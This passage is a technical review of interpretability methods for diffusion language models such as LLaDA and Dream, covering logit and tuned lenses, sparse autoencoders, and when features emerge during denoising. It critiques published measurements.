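For Dream, a researcher also has to apply the lens one position to the left of the mask. In "The capital of France is □ □", the guess for the first mask comes from the vector at "is", and the guess for the second comes from the vector at the first mask. Some of Dream's predictions therefore come from the vector at a real word, whereas all of LLaDA's come from the vector at a mask. Researchers who report masked and visible positions separately also have to state whether, for Dream, these labels refer to the position where they apply the lens or the position being predicted.

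Training sets no target at visible positions, so a readout there is not a prediction. In LLaDA, the input already contains the token, so a matching readout shows only that the token's identity can still be decoded from the residual stream. The lens can measure how far through the layers that identity remains decodable as each layer adds other information.

### The layer-by-step grid

The most detailed measurements come from *Steering Without Breaking*, in which Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah introduced the Diffusion Logit Lens. They applied the lens at many layers during every denoising step as four models generated text, and compared its top token at each position with the token in the finished text. Agreement is the percentage of positions where the two match.

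MDLM and SEDD take the noise level as an extra input, and their output stage uses it to rescale the residual stream before the unembedding. So Zhou and colleagues also ran a version of the lens that includes this rescaling for these two models. The table gives the highest agreement in each grid.

| Model | Samples | Steps | Logit lens | Lens with noise level | How agreement rises with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
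| MDLM | 200 | 128 | 8% | 87% | gradually |
| SEDD | 200 | 256 | 72% | 86% | gradually |
| Dream | 100 | 64 | 93% | not applicable | sharply at layer 22 of 28 |
| LLaDA | 64 | 64 | 100% | not applicable | sharply at layer 26 of 32 |

The plain lens leaves out part of MDLM's output stage, which is a simpler explanation for the gap than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the noise level fundamentally transforms the representation. This omission makes the lens fail even at the last layer, where no other computation is missing. A lens for such a model has to include the whole output stage. LLaDA and Dream have no noise input, so they don't have this problem.

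With the noise level included, MDLM's agreement rises with both layer depth and denoising step. The last two columns below, which are not in the paper, show each figure divided by the final block's figure at the same step.

| MDLM layer | Step 0 | Step 64 | Step 127 | Relative to final block, step 64 | Relative to final block, step 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% | 19% | 24% |
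| Block 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% | 63% | 63% |
| Block 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% | 89% | 89% |
| Block 11 (final) | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% | 100% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues describe a diagonal pattern, in which accurate predictions need both more layers and more steps. Most of this pattern is what one would get by multiplying one curve for depth by another for denoising progress, so it is weak evidence that the two interact. At the final block, the lens gives the model's actual output, so the rise from 3.6 to 86.9 percent in the bottom row comes entirely from denoising. When accuracy at each layer is divided by the final block's accuracy at the same step, the profile over depth is almost the same at step 64 as at step 127. At step 0, the results show almost nothing about the effect of depth, because even the model's final output rarely matches the eventual text.

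Visible positions inflate the figures further. At the last step, the final block matched the finished text at only 53.1 percent of positions still masked. For the overall figure to reach 86.9 percent, at least 72 percent of positions must have been visible by then. Zhou and colleagues also report agreement above 80 percent at visible positions from block 5 onward. But overall agreement at block 5 was only 54.9 percent in the last step, so the 80 percent figure probably doesn't hold at every step.

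The growth at masked positions, from 3.6 to 53.1 percent, is more informative. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as the model planning tokens before it writes them, but some growth would happen even without planning, because each new visible token narrows the choices for its neighbours.

In Dream, agreement at visible positions peaked at 97.6 percent halfway through generation and fell to 66.4 percent by the last step. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar input, because the text contains very few masks by then. That may be right, but Dream's training never covered its output at visible positions, so the fall doesn't show that its predictions for the remaining masks got worse.

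Neighbouring steps in such a grid are also far from independent. Zhong and colleagues compared LLaDA's final-layer vectors at consecutive steps and found a cosine similarity of roughly 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. *CAI-DLLM* (2026), which proposes a faster generation method, reports that early layers change substantially less between steps than deep ones, based on 1,319 maths prompts. A grid with 64 steps therefore provides much less evidence than 64 separate texts would.

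### Are the sharp boundaries real?

The boundaries in the large models both lie about four fifths of the way through the network. Zhou and colleagues conclude that small models form predictions gradually, while large ones shift sharply from layers that encode abstract meaning to layers that predict particular tokens.

But these models differ in more than size. The small ones have 12 layers and needed the version of the lens with the noise level. For the large ones, the formula in the paper multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix without the final normalisation. Leaving that out can change which token comes first, because the normalisation doesn't only divide the vector by its length, which would keep the order the same, but also multiplies each number in it by its own learned weight. The logit lens can also miss predictions in earlier layers. GPT-Neo's seemed to appear abruptly at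 layer 21 until the tuned lens found them earlier.

Zhong and colleagues did include the final normalisation when they applied the logit lens to LLaDA. They tested the instruction-tuned version on ten school maths problems from GSM8K, with answers of 128 tokens written in 64 steps. Early layers predicted the final text poorly, and predictions again improved most clearly in the last layers, at both masked and visible positions. The missing normalisation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the late boundary. Looking only at the top token does not fully explain it either, because the probability and rank of the eventual token also rose mainly in the late layers.

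Yet Zhong and colleagues describe the process as smooth, because the vectors change little from one layer to the next. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was 0.93, and the main exception was the first layer. This is compatible with a late boundary, because a similarity of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, and a few layers of such turns can take a vector far from the directions that the unembedding matrix uses.

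There is direct evidence that the layers before the boundary contain information that the lens misses. In *Steering Without Breaking*, a simple classifier trained on Dream's vectors distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 95 percent accuracy at layer 8 and 97.6 percent at layer 13. In LLaDA, accuracy reached 97.3 percent at layer 20. Half of each review was masked in both tests. These results don't prove that the layers also encode the identity of a missing token, but they do show that a layer can contain information even when its lens readout makes no sense.

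The boundaries are also averages over positions. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked the answer digits and some earlier digits in 2,000 worked arithmetic solutions, then ran LLaDA and Dream once on each masked version. They applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers, using the final normalisation and Dream's shift. For every answer digit, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, had the same top token.

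This design avoids the main weakness of the layer-by-step grid because it compares predictions from a single pass with the correct digit, so progress over denoising steps can't affect the result. Predictions that had held for more layers were more often right, even when the model's final confidence was similar. Among Dream's predictions with a final probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the error rate was 26.5 percent if the top token had held for at least two layers and 4.6 percent if it had held for at least ten. Ten layers back from the end of Dream is layer 19, so the lens can read some tokens a few layers before the boundary at layer 22. Digits may be an easy case, since there are only ten of them.

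A token could also remain the top prediction while its probability fell from its peak, and such predictions were more often wrong. Among Dream's predictions that had stayed the same for five to eight layers, the error rate rose from 4.6 to 23.7 percent as the fall grew larger.

He, Liu and colleagues built a sampler on these signals. A rule based only on how long a token had stayed unchanged reduced LLaDA's score on HumanEval, the set of programming tasks, from 43.3 to 31.1 percent. Adding a penalty for falling probability raised the score to 41.5 percent. The lens thus gives information about correctness that the final probability does not, but a stable readout is not a reliable sign that a prediction is finished.

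### Tuned lenses for models that fill masks

A tuned lens could show whether the late boundaries come from the models or from the logit lens. As of December 2026, no one appears to have trained a tuned lens on LLaDA or Dream. He, Liu and colleagues discuss the method but train no probes.

The closest work is on proteins. A protein language model treats a protein as a sentence whose tokens are the roughly 20 amino acids. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues studied seven families of these models, including two diffusion families, DPLM and DPLM2, and masked encoders such as ESM2. They trained a tuned lens for every layer on about 435,000 protein sequences. For the masked and diffusion models, they used only the masked tokens, which excluded the meaningless outputs at visible positions. Training took only 250 to 750 steps, depending on the model's width.

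Siji and colleagues then tested the lenses on 40 other proteins with 15 percent of the tokens masked. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they compared each layer with the final layer in the same pass. In every family, the readout moved closer to the final distribution with depth. The top amino acid often matched the final one from early layers onward, while the KL divergence fell more clearly in the later layers. They conclude that the later layers mostly adjust the model's confidence and seldom change its choice of amino acid.

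These results show that a tuned lens can be trained on masked positions and gives orderly results in diffusion models. They don't show that the correction is necessary, because Siji and colleagues did not compare the two lenses on the same inputs. They used the tuned lens for amino acid sequences and the logit lens for inputs that describe a protein's three-dimensional structure. The experiment also has no denoising steps, so it doesn't show whether one correction would work at every mask rate. Agreement on the top token is also easier to reach with 20 candidates than with LLaDA's 126,000.

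Matrix size should not be an obstacle for LLaDA. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the matrix for one layer would have about 17 million entries, whereas a new output matrix for each layer would need more than 500 million. The training data would have to cover all mask rates, because the constant that later layers contribute may change as the text fills in. For Dream, the target would have to include the one-position shift.

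The choice of training target matters more, and the safer target is the model's output at the same denoising step. The finished text, which is what the grid measures, depends on later passes, so a lens trained to predict it could learn to predict tokens that the model has not yet computed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a similar risk for autoregressive models, where a tuned lens trained on the true probabilities instead of the model's own may bring out mechanisms that the model does not use.

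One lens might work for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on the autoregressive LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, where it did nearly as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Moving a lens from Qwen to Dream would be a much harder test because Dream's training also changed the direction of attention, but the result would help show how much of Qwen's internal format remains in Dream.

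### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect correction would not remove the most basic objection to the logit lens, made in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the method is fundamentally correlational. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that presents such methods to non-experts, explains that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The tuned lens has the same limitation. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object. From the tuned lens readouts for "yes" and "no", they could recover details they had not asked about.

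The objection is stronger for diffusion models. A lens shows only what a position's vector implies about the token at that position. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* argues that masked positions also hold intermediate results for other positions. If so, a vector can be useful to the model even when the lens decodes it as nonsense.

Changing something inside the model can test whether a lens relies on the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, then removed them from the model's own vectors. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too, which is evidence that the lens and the model relied on much the same information. The experiment used only autoregressive models.

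In a cruder test on LLaDA, Zhong and colleagues skipped groups of four layers during generation and counted correct answers on their ten maths problems. The intact model solved seven, but it solved none without layers 1 to 4, three without layers 15 to 18, and one without layers 29 to 32. The counts are rough with only ten problems, but they suggest that LLaDA relies on layers 15 to 18, well before layer 26, where the logit lens starts to recover its tokens.

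## Training sparse autoencoders on masked and visible positions

A logit lens shows only what a vector implies about particular tokens. Language models also represent things like a text's topic or tone, which researchers look for with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a diffusion model, the vectors for a text depend on which of its tokens are masked, so researchers have to decide what fraction of tokens to mask in the SAE's training texts and which positions to take vectors from.

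### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $h$, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, the matching entry of $h$ is the strength of that feature in this vector, and $b_D$ is a constant that goes into every reconstruction. In its original form, training minimises

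$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, and its weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours using few features. Without a penalty like this, a dictionary with more features than the vector has numbers could copy every vector perfectly without revealing anything.

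*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that the penalty also makes the remaining activations too small. The Top-K variant avoids this by keeping the $K$ largest activations at each position and setting the others to zero. This lets the researcher directly choose the number of active features, usually written $L_0$. Both of the main SAE projects on diffusion language models use Top-K.

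Neither training version rewards features for having a meaning people can name or for playing a part in the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat good reconstruction, interpretability and faithfulness as separate claims that need separate tests.

### Choosing positions and mask rates

For *DLM-Scope*, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of dictionary for each diffusion model. They drew a mask rate at random between 0 and 1, masked a text at that rate, and ran the model on it once. One kind of dictionary learned only from the vectors at masked positions, and the other only from those at visible positions. If $S$ is the chosen set of positions in a masked text $x_t$, the reconstruction part of the loss is

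$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x^i-\hat{x}^i\|_2^2\right]$$

where $x^i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ in one layer.

Differences between the masked-position and visible-position dictionaries may reflect how much of the surrounding text was visible, as well as the type of position. The formula divides by $|S|$, which gives each text the same total weight, but the appendix describes pooling all positions and treating each as one example. With pooling, a text at a mask rate of 0.9 contributes nine times as many masked examples as a text of the same length at 0.1. Three quarters of the masked examples then come from texts that are more than half masked, and three quarters of the visible examples come from texts that are less than half masked.

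Randomly masked text also differs from the inputs the model receives during generation, so an SAE trained on it may be less reliable on vectors from generation.

*Steering Without Breaking* used a simpler method, training one dictionary per layer for all positions and mask rates. It covered three layers each of MDLM and SEDD and four each of LLaDA and Dream. Each dictionary had 12,288 to 16,384 features, with 32 active at a time.

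Wang and colleagues compared each diffusion model with an autoregressive one. They trained SAEs on layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 of Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 26 and 30 of LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. Every SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. Dream and Qwen make the better comparison because Dream started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA and LLaMA have similar architectures but no shared training, so differences between their SAEs could have many causes.

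The appendix's table of trained dictionaries lists 150 million tokens for every model, with six levels of sparsity at each layer. The appendix also mentions a budget of 1 million tokens for quick checks, which would be very little for 16,000 features. If the 150 million figure counts tokens of text, a dictionary for masked positions was trained on only about half as many vectors as Qwen's, because half of the tokens are masked on average. Zhou and colleagues used a similar amount, between 164 and 328 million vectors per dictionary, judging by their batch sizes and training steps.

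### How well the dictionaries reconstruct the vectors

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance. Wang and colleagues divide the average squared error of the reconstructions by the average squared length of the original vectors, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Explained variance rose steadily in both diffusion models as the SAE used more features. Early and middle layers reached high values with moderately few active features, while deep layers needed more.

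This version of the measure can overstate how good a reconstruction is, because the denominator includes whatever all the vectors have in common. Suppose the vectors at masked positions are (10, 1) half the time and (10, −1) the other half. An SAE that always returned (10, 0) would have an error of 1 against an average squared length of 101, so its explained variance would be 0.99, even though it would have lost the second coordinate, the only one that differs between positions. The constant $b_D$ can produce this reconstruction without any features.

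Masked positions are especially prone to this problem because they all start from the same embedding and still differ little in early layers. Subtracting the average vector before computing the denominator fixes it, and the SAE in the example would then score 0. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) does this for an image model.

The second measure is the change in the loss on masked tokens when the reconstruction replaces the residual stream. The common part of the vectors can't inflate this result as easily, because an SAE that loses information the model needs should make the model's predictions worse. Deep layers were again the most sensitive when the SAE used very few features. Using more features generally brought the change closer to zero.

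### Why a reconstruction can lower the loss

Wang and colleagues found that replacing early-layer vectors with very sparse reconstructions lowered the loss of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA. In the autoregressive models, this effect was absent or much weaker, and the replacement usually raised the loss.

This is odd because an SAE is trained to copy vectors, not to predict text. A perfect copy would leave the loss unchanged, so any improvement must come from reconstruction errors, which could lower the loss for several reasons.

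The errors might help by removing harmful information about masks. Piskorz and colleagues showed that extra masks make it harder for LLaDA to find relevant examples in a long prompt. A reconstruction with few features may drop some of the mask information that interferes with finding those examples, while later layers recover anything useful from the rest of the text. If so, the improvement should grow with the number of masks and be larger in LLaDA than in Dream, whose accuracy fell much less with extra masks.

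The errors might instead make the model less confident. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at nine positions out of ten and 0.01 at the tenth. Its average loss is 0.47. If a disturbance changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.33, although the model may choose the same tokens. Measuring accuracy alongside the loss would reveal this.

A third possibility is that the dictionary shifts the vectors towards those typical of the Common Pile, which supplied the dictionary's training texts and, apparently, the test texts. This could help a model that had seen little text of that kind. A test on a different collection would show whether the benefit depends on using the same source for training and testing.

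How the loss is measured might also contribute to the improvement. The measure weights each masked token by $1/t$, but Dream's training used a separate weight for every token, so Dream was never trained to minimise this exact quantity. Mishandling Dream's one-position shift could also produce a false improvement by making the original loss too high. Or the improvement could be due to chance, because a loss weighted by $1/t$ varies a lot between random maskings, as Nie and colleagues found.

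The published comparisons narrow the list of possible explanations somewhat. Dream's peculiarities can't be the whole explanation, because LLaDA shows the same pattern with no shift, no autoregressive ancestor, and the same $1/t$ weight in its training loss. Chance is also unlikely, because the pattern appears in both models, always in early layers and with few features. The Qwen and LLaMA comparisons used the same text and the same kind of SAE, so the text and SAE type don't lower the loss by themselves, though they might in combination with some property of diffusion models. The comparisons can't distinguish between less distraction, lower confidence and a better match with the Common Pile.

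It would be especially useful to also test random noise of the same size as the SAE's error. If adding the noise lowered the loss too, the effect would be evidence about how these models respond to disturbance, not about the dictionary.

A faithful reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a loss change of −0.1 is as much a departure as one of +0.1, and a lower loss is not evidence of a faithful dictionary. A researcher who studied features from a reconstruction that lowered the loss would be explaining a slightly better model than the real one. Even a change of zero can be misleading, because improvements on some tokens may cancel out damage on others. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions avoids this because it counts a change in either direction as a difference.

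### What the features respond to

To test whether the features have recognisable meanings, Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o mini, as a judge. They ran Dream on 5 million tokens and examined up to 1,000 features per dictionary, excluding those that were almost never active. For each feature, the judge received passages with the most strongly activating words marked and wrote a one-sentence description. It then used the description to predict which unmarked passages would activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share of passages it classified correctly.

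The paper gives four examples, and their scores vary widely:

| Description of the feature | Passages the judge picked | Passages that activated it | Picked correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ht" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| The Internet of Things | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Single-letter variables in formulas | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.71 |
| The letter "e" | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.29 |

The scores imply that the judge saw 14 passages each time, of which only four activated the feature. A judge that always answered "none" would therefore get ten right and score 0.71, the same as for the feature that supposedly detects variables. That feature's description may still be useful, because the judge found three of the four active passages. But an average score for a dictionary would be hard to interpret without the score for always answering "none".

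The examples also highlight real words, so they don't show how to label a feature that is active at masks. One option is to show the judge the token hidden under each mask. The description would then cover those tokens, which the model may not have predicted yet. Another option is to describe the surrounding visible text, but a feature that depends on distant words could be hard to recognise that way.

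Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens that the feature makes more likely. This works equally well for features that respond to masks. They applied it to the features whose activity differed most between two kinds of text, such as sports and business news. In Dream, one sports feature made "team", "Players" and "game" more likely, and one business feature did the same for "computer" and "software". In LLaDA, a feature for negative film reviews made several forms of "avoid" more likely.

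Zhou and colleagues conclude that the selected features are coherent, but their own list is mixed. One of MDLM's three strongest sports features favoured "dyl", "anooga", "rongh", "ickets" and "Sorceress". (Some of these could be fragments of sports words, such as "Chattanooga" and "wickets", but that is a generous reading.)

Clear labels would still be limited evidence about the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs scored similarly for interpretability whether they were trained on randomised or real networks. A randomised network has learned nothing, so its features may only reflect patterns in the input text. No one seems to have run a comparable test on a diffusion language model. The results would be easy to interpret at masked positions, because the input there contains no word for a feature to copy and any information about the missing token has to come from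 the context.

### Using a dictionary on another model

Training dozens of dictionaries for every new version of a model takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream also work on its instruction-tuned version. They compared the base model's dictionaries for masked positions with new ones trained on the instruction-tuned model with the same settings.

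At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the old and new dictionaries had almost the same explained variance and effect on the loss. This held both for randomly masked text and for 30-token answers that the model wrote in 30 denoising steps. The second result also suggests that SAEs trained on random masking work on text from real generation, at least for short answers.

The exception was layer 27, where the base dictionaries raised the loss much more than the new ones did, particularly on the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base dictionaries lack directions that instruction tuning made important. Any such gap probably raises the loss more at this layer because of its position. Dream has 28 layers, so layer 27 is the last if the numbering starts at 0, as is common, and no later layer could then compensate for an error before it reaches the logits.

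They also tried the reverse, inserting dictionaries from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. At every layer, these affected the loss about as much as the base model's own dictionaries did. Instruction tuning may have caused this asymmetry by adding directions at the deepest layer while keeping most of the old ones. In layer 1, the two sets of dictionaries differed clearly in explained variance but hardly at all in their effect on the loss.

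These results support reusing a dictionary for reconstruction, but they don't show that each feature keeps its meaning. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors equally well from different features, and instruction tuning could change when a feature is active without changing its direction. A researcher who reuses the feature labels should at least check some of them on the new model.

Applying an SAE trained on Qwen to Dream would be more informative, because it would show how many of Qwen's features survived the change to bidirectional attention and masks. No one appears to have published such a test as of December 2026, although most of what it requires already exists. Wang and colleagues have SAEs for both models at the same six layers, with the same number of features and the same training text. Dream also inherited Qwen's layout, so a Qwen SAE fits Dream's vectors without conversion.

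A natural first test would apply Qwen's SAEs to visible positions in lightly masked text, where Dream's input looks most like Qwen's. Masked positions would be a harder test because Qwen's SAEs were never trained on the mask symbol. The results would need to be compared with those from Dream's own dictionaries and from a dictionary of random directions. If Qwen's features reconstructed Dream's vectors nearly as well as Dream's own, much of the autoregressive structure would have survived in Dream.

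A failure would be harder to interpret, since Dream might have kept the same features but rotated them into new directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* addresses a similar problem by learning a map from one model's residual stream to another's, which can be used to transfer an SAE. Researchers could also train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the vectors of two models together, to find features they share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one on 100 million pairs of matching vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Matching should be easier for Qwen2.5 and Dream if they split text into the same tokens, but only Dream's visible positions have a counterpart in Qwen2.5.

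### One dictionary for all steps, or several

Both projects on language models train a single dictionary across all mask rates. This gives each feature the same direction throughout generation, so a researcher can follow it from step to step. However, the features may describe an average over very different situations and fit none of them well.

Zhou and colleagues checked for this in MDLM. They split the range of mask rates into five equal parts and grouped their data accordingly. In each group, they measured how well a feature separated positive from negative film reviews, or sports from business news. The measure, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between the feature's average activations in the two kinds of text, divided by the typical spread of the activations.

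Zhou and colleagues then computed how much $d$ varied between the five groups, relative to its average, for the 20 most discriminating features at each layer. The median variation was between 14 and 22 percent, depending on the layer and the topic. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that features vary by less than 15 percent, but only 20 to 60 percent of these features varied that little. Choosing the features by their overall $d$ may also have favoured stable ones, since a feature that works only at certain mask rates has a lower overall $d$.

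The effect of masking on $d$ varied by feature. One sentiment feature had a $d$ between 0.065 and 0.073 at every mask rate. Another rose from 0.007 in nearly complete text to 0.170 in nearly blank text. Most topic features became less discriminating as the text contained more masks, while sentiment features were about evenly split. A pooled dictionary thus contains some features that remain stable throughout generation, but a feature's activation can mean different things at different stages.

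Researchers have tried more designs on image diffusion models. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) trains separate dictionaries for different steps. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary that also receives the current step and uses it to rescale and shift the vector before encoding it. The pooled design is also used for image diffusion, in SAeUron.

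Giving the SAE the current generation step seems to help only modestly in some cases. When Lei and Yao removed this information from their SAE, the average overlap between the sets of features they found for a concept at different stages of generation fell slightly, from 0.735 to 0.720. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trained related networks called transcoders on an image model, found that this information helped little for vectors that represent the image but a lot for vectors that represent the prompt.

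The most direct comparison is by Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They changed the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps during generation, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the step from the resulting change in the features. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

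Some of their dictionaries learned from the vectors themselves, and others from residuals, the parts of each vector that a linear formula could not predict from the vector at the previous step. Some also treated the vectors from all steps as one long vector, so that each feature describes how the vector changes across all the steps.

| Dictionary | Correct step, all features | Correct step, five features | Explained variance of the vectors |
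|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, from residuals | 63% | 42% | 0.44 |
| Pooled over steps | 35% | 32% | 0.53 |
| Whole course, from vectors | 31% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Whole course, from residuals | 45% | 40% | 0.47 |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction was among the worst at revealing when the change happened. Most of its features represented content carried over from earlier steps. Separate dictionaries did best when all features were used, partly because each feature belongs to one step and so identifies that step. But to follow a feature from one step to the next, a researcher must first match it to a feature in another dictionary. Yeung and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from reconstruction alone which dictionary is best for interpretation.

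In a second image model, they compared their residual method with a dictionary given the step as an input, in the style of *TIDE*. With five features, the residual method identified the right step out of three 62 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the *TIDE*-style dictionary. The gap disappeared once they removed the information in the overall size of the change.

These designs would need some changes for text. Training a separate dictionary for each of 128 steps at six layers would mean 768 dictionaries per model. The mask rate is also a better measure of progress than the step number, because the user chooses how many steps to take, and step 32 is halfway through a 64-step generation but a quarter of the way through a 128-step one. Adding the mask rate as an explicit input to a pooled dictionary might make little difference, since the vectors it trains on may already contain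 some of that information. Catruna and Radoi could read the mask rate from the vector at a single position in small diffusion models.

The residual method predicts each vector from the one at the previous step, which suits LLaDA because its vectors change little between most steps. But when the sampler decodes a position, the input there switches abruptly from the mask to a token, which doesn't happen with images. Positions are decoded at different steps, so a linear formula fitted to all positions at a given step would mix those that had just been decoded with those that had not. Separate formulas would probably work better for positions that stay masked, positions that stay visible, and positions that change from one to the other.

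## When features appear during denoising

Researchers can use a dictionary trained across all mask rates to measure when a feature appears during generation. Emergence here means the growth of the feature's activation over the denoising steps.

A feature's emergence is separate from decoding, the single step at which the sampler replaces a mask with a token. Suppose a model is writing a football report and position 30 is still masked. The visible words nearby may already make a sports feature strong there, long before the sampler chooses a token. After decoding, the feature can keep growing or fade even though the token stays the same.

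### How to measure emergence

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah tracked features for topic, sentiment and style in MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA and Dream. They compared 5,000 sports articles with 5,000 business articles for topic, positive film reviews with an equal number of negative ones for sentiment, and formal text with informal text for style. They masked each text at rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ranked the features by how well they separated the two kinds of text, again using Cohen's $d$. They tracked the top 20 features for each attribute at each layer.

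The style data for LLaDA and Dream included only 263 formal and 263 informal reviews, because few film reviews are clearly informal. Zhou and colleagues tracked informality in these two models, whose text is already mostly formal, and formality in MDLM and SEDD.

Each model then generated 5,000 texts. A separate classifier picked out the ones that clearly expressed the attribute, which left 7 to 18 percent of the texts for topic and 22 to 64 percent for sentiment. Zhou and colleagues averaged the feature activations over these texts at every step and divided the run into eight equal blocks. If $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the share of emergence in block $b$ is

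$$f_b = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \bar{h}_{\mathrm{end}(b)}-\bar{h}_{\mathrm{start}(b)}\big)}{\sum_{b'}\max\big(0,\ \bar{h}_{\mathrm{end}(b')}-\bar{h}_{\mathrm{start}(b')}\big)}$$

For example, in a run with four blocks, the activation might start at 0.1 and be 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 at the ends of the blocks. The changes are +0.4, −0.1, +0.2 and 0. The formula leaves out the decrease, so the first block gets two thirds of the emergence and the third block gets one third.

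The shares describe only the timing of the growth. If every change in the example were a thousand times smaller, the shares would be identical, so a nearly flat curve can produce a profile that is mostly noise. This seems to have happened with informality, whose curves were flat or falling at some layers of LLaDA and Dream. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed the informality profiles with 4, 8 or 16 blocks, the average cosine similarity between the versions was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.73 to 0.90 for the other attributes.

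### The profiles of four models

The table shows the share of feature emergence that occurred in the first eighth of the denoising run, at the deepest layer with an SAE. If emergence were spread evenly across the run, this share would be 12.5 percent.

| Model | Layer | Positions to fill | Steps | Share of emergence in the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 7 of 12 | 1,024 | 1,024 | topic 71% |
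| SEDD | 7 of 12 | 1,024 | 1,024 | topic 75% |
| LLaDA | 26 of 32 | 64 | 64 | sentiment about 72%, topic and style 27–35% |
| Dream | 23 of 28 | 64 | 256 | none |

In MDLM, topic features reached half of their total emergence at step 22, or 2 percent of the run, and sentiment features did so at step 232, or 23 percent. *Learn and Steer*, a version of the same work listed at ICML 2026, gives similar timings in its abstract but doesn't mention that they come from MDLM. It also says topic "commits" within the first 2 percent, which is too strong because topic features have only half emerged by then.

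Topic features still rise strikingly early. If MDLM fills positions at an even rate, only about 22 of the 1,024 tokens are visible at step 22. This doesn't show that the topic was set from the start. MDLM had no prompt in these runs, so every text began from the same row of masks and had the same activations at the first step. Any difference between a text that becomes about sport and one that becomes about business must come from the tokens that the sampler drew at random. A few early words such as "goal" or "coach" could be enough to push the rest of the text towards sport.

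Decoding alone could also cause part of a rise in average activation. If a feature has an activation of 0.1 at masked positions and 0.5 at visible ones, its average over the whole text grows from 0.1 to 0.5 as the text fills in, even if neither value changes. Zhou and colleagues provide a way to check this. They divide the activation at masked positions by the sum of the activations at masked and visible positions, so a result above 0.5 means the feature is stronger at masked positions.

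For MDLM's topic features, this ratio was about 0.55 to 0.80 early in generation. Replacing masks with tokens would therefore tend to lower their average activation, so decoding alone can't explain their rise. For sentiment, the ratio started at about 0.10 in layer 5 and 0.65 in layer 7, so decoding alone could explain the rise in layer 5 but not in the early part of the run in layer 7.

In LLaDA, topic features were stronger at masked positions in layers 8 to 14 but stronger at visible tokens in deeper layers. Zhou and colleagues call features that are stronger at masked positions "anticipatory" and again interpret this pattern as planning, but topic information from the visible words could also activate these features.

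A more serious problem is that the curves include only texts that ended up expressing the attribute. Some features may respond to the first visible tokens whatever the text is about, because the input is no longer all masks. Comparing the curves with those for texts on other subjects would separate this general response from a response to the topic. The comparison is especially important for MDLM, because most of its topic features distinguish sports from business less well in heavily masked text, and at step 22 the text is about 98 percent masked.

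The profiles also seem to depend heavily on the layer. Zhou and colleagues measure how concentrated a profile is by squaring the eight shares, adding them up and multiplying the sum by eight. The score is 1 for an even spread and 8 if all emergence falls in one block. A block with 72 percent of the emergence implies a score of at least 4.1, but LLaDA's sentiment features scored only 1.68 at the layer used for this analysis. The early peak at layer 26 is therefore a poor guide to when sentiment appears in LLaDA as a whole.

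### Why Dream's features appear so late

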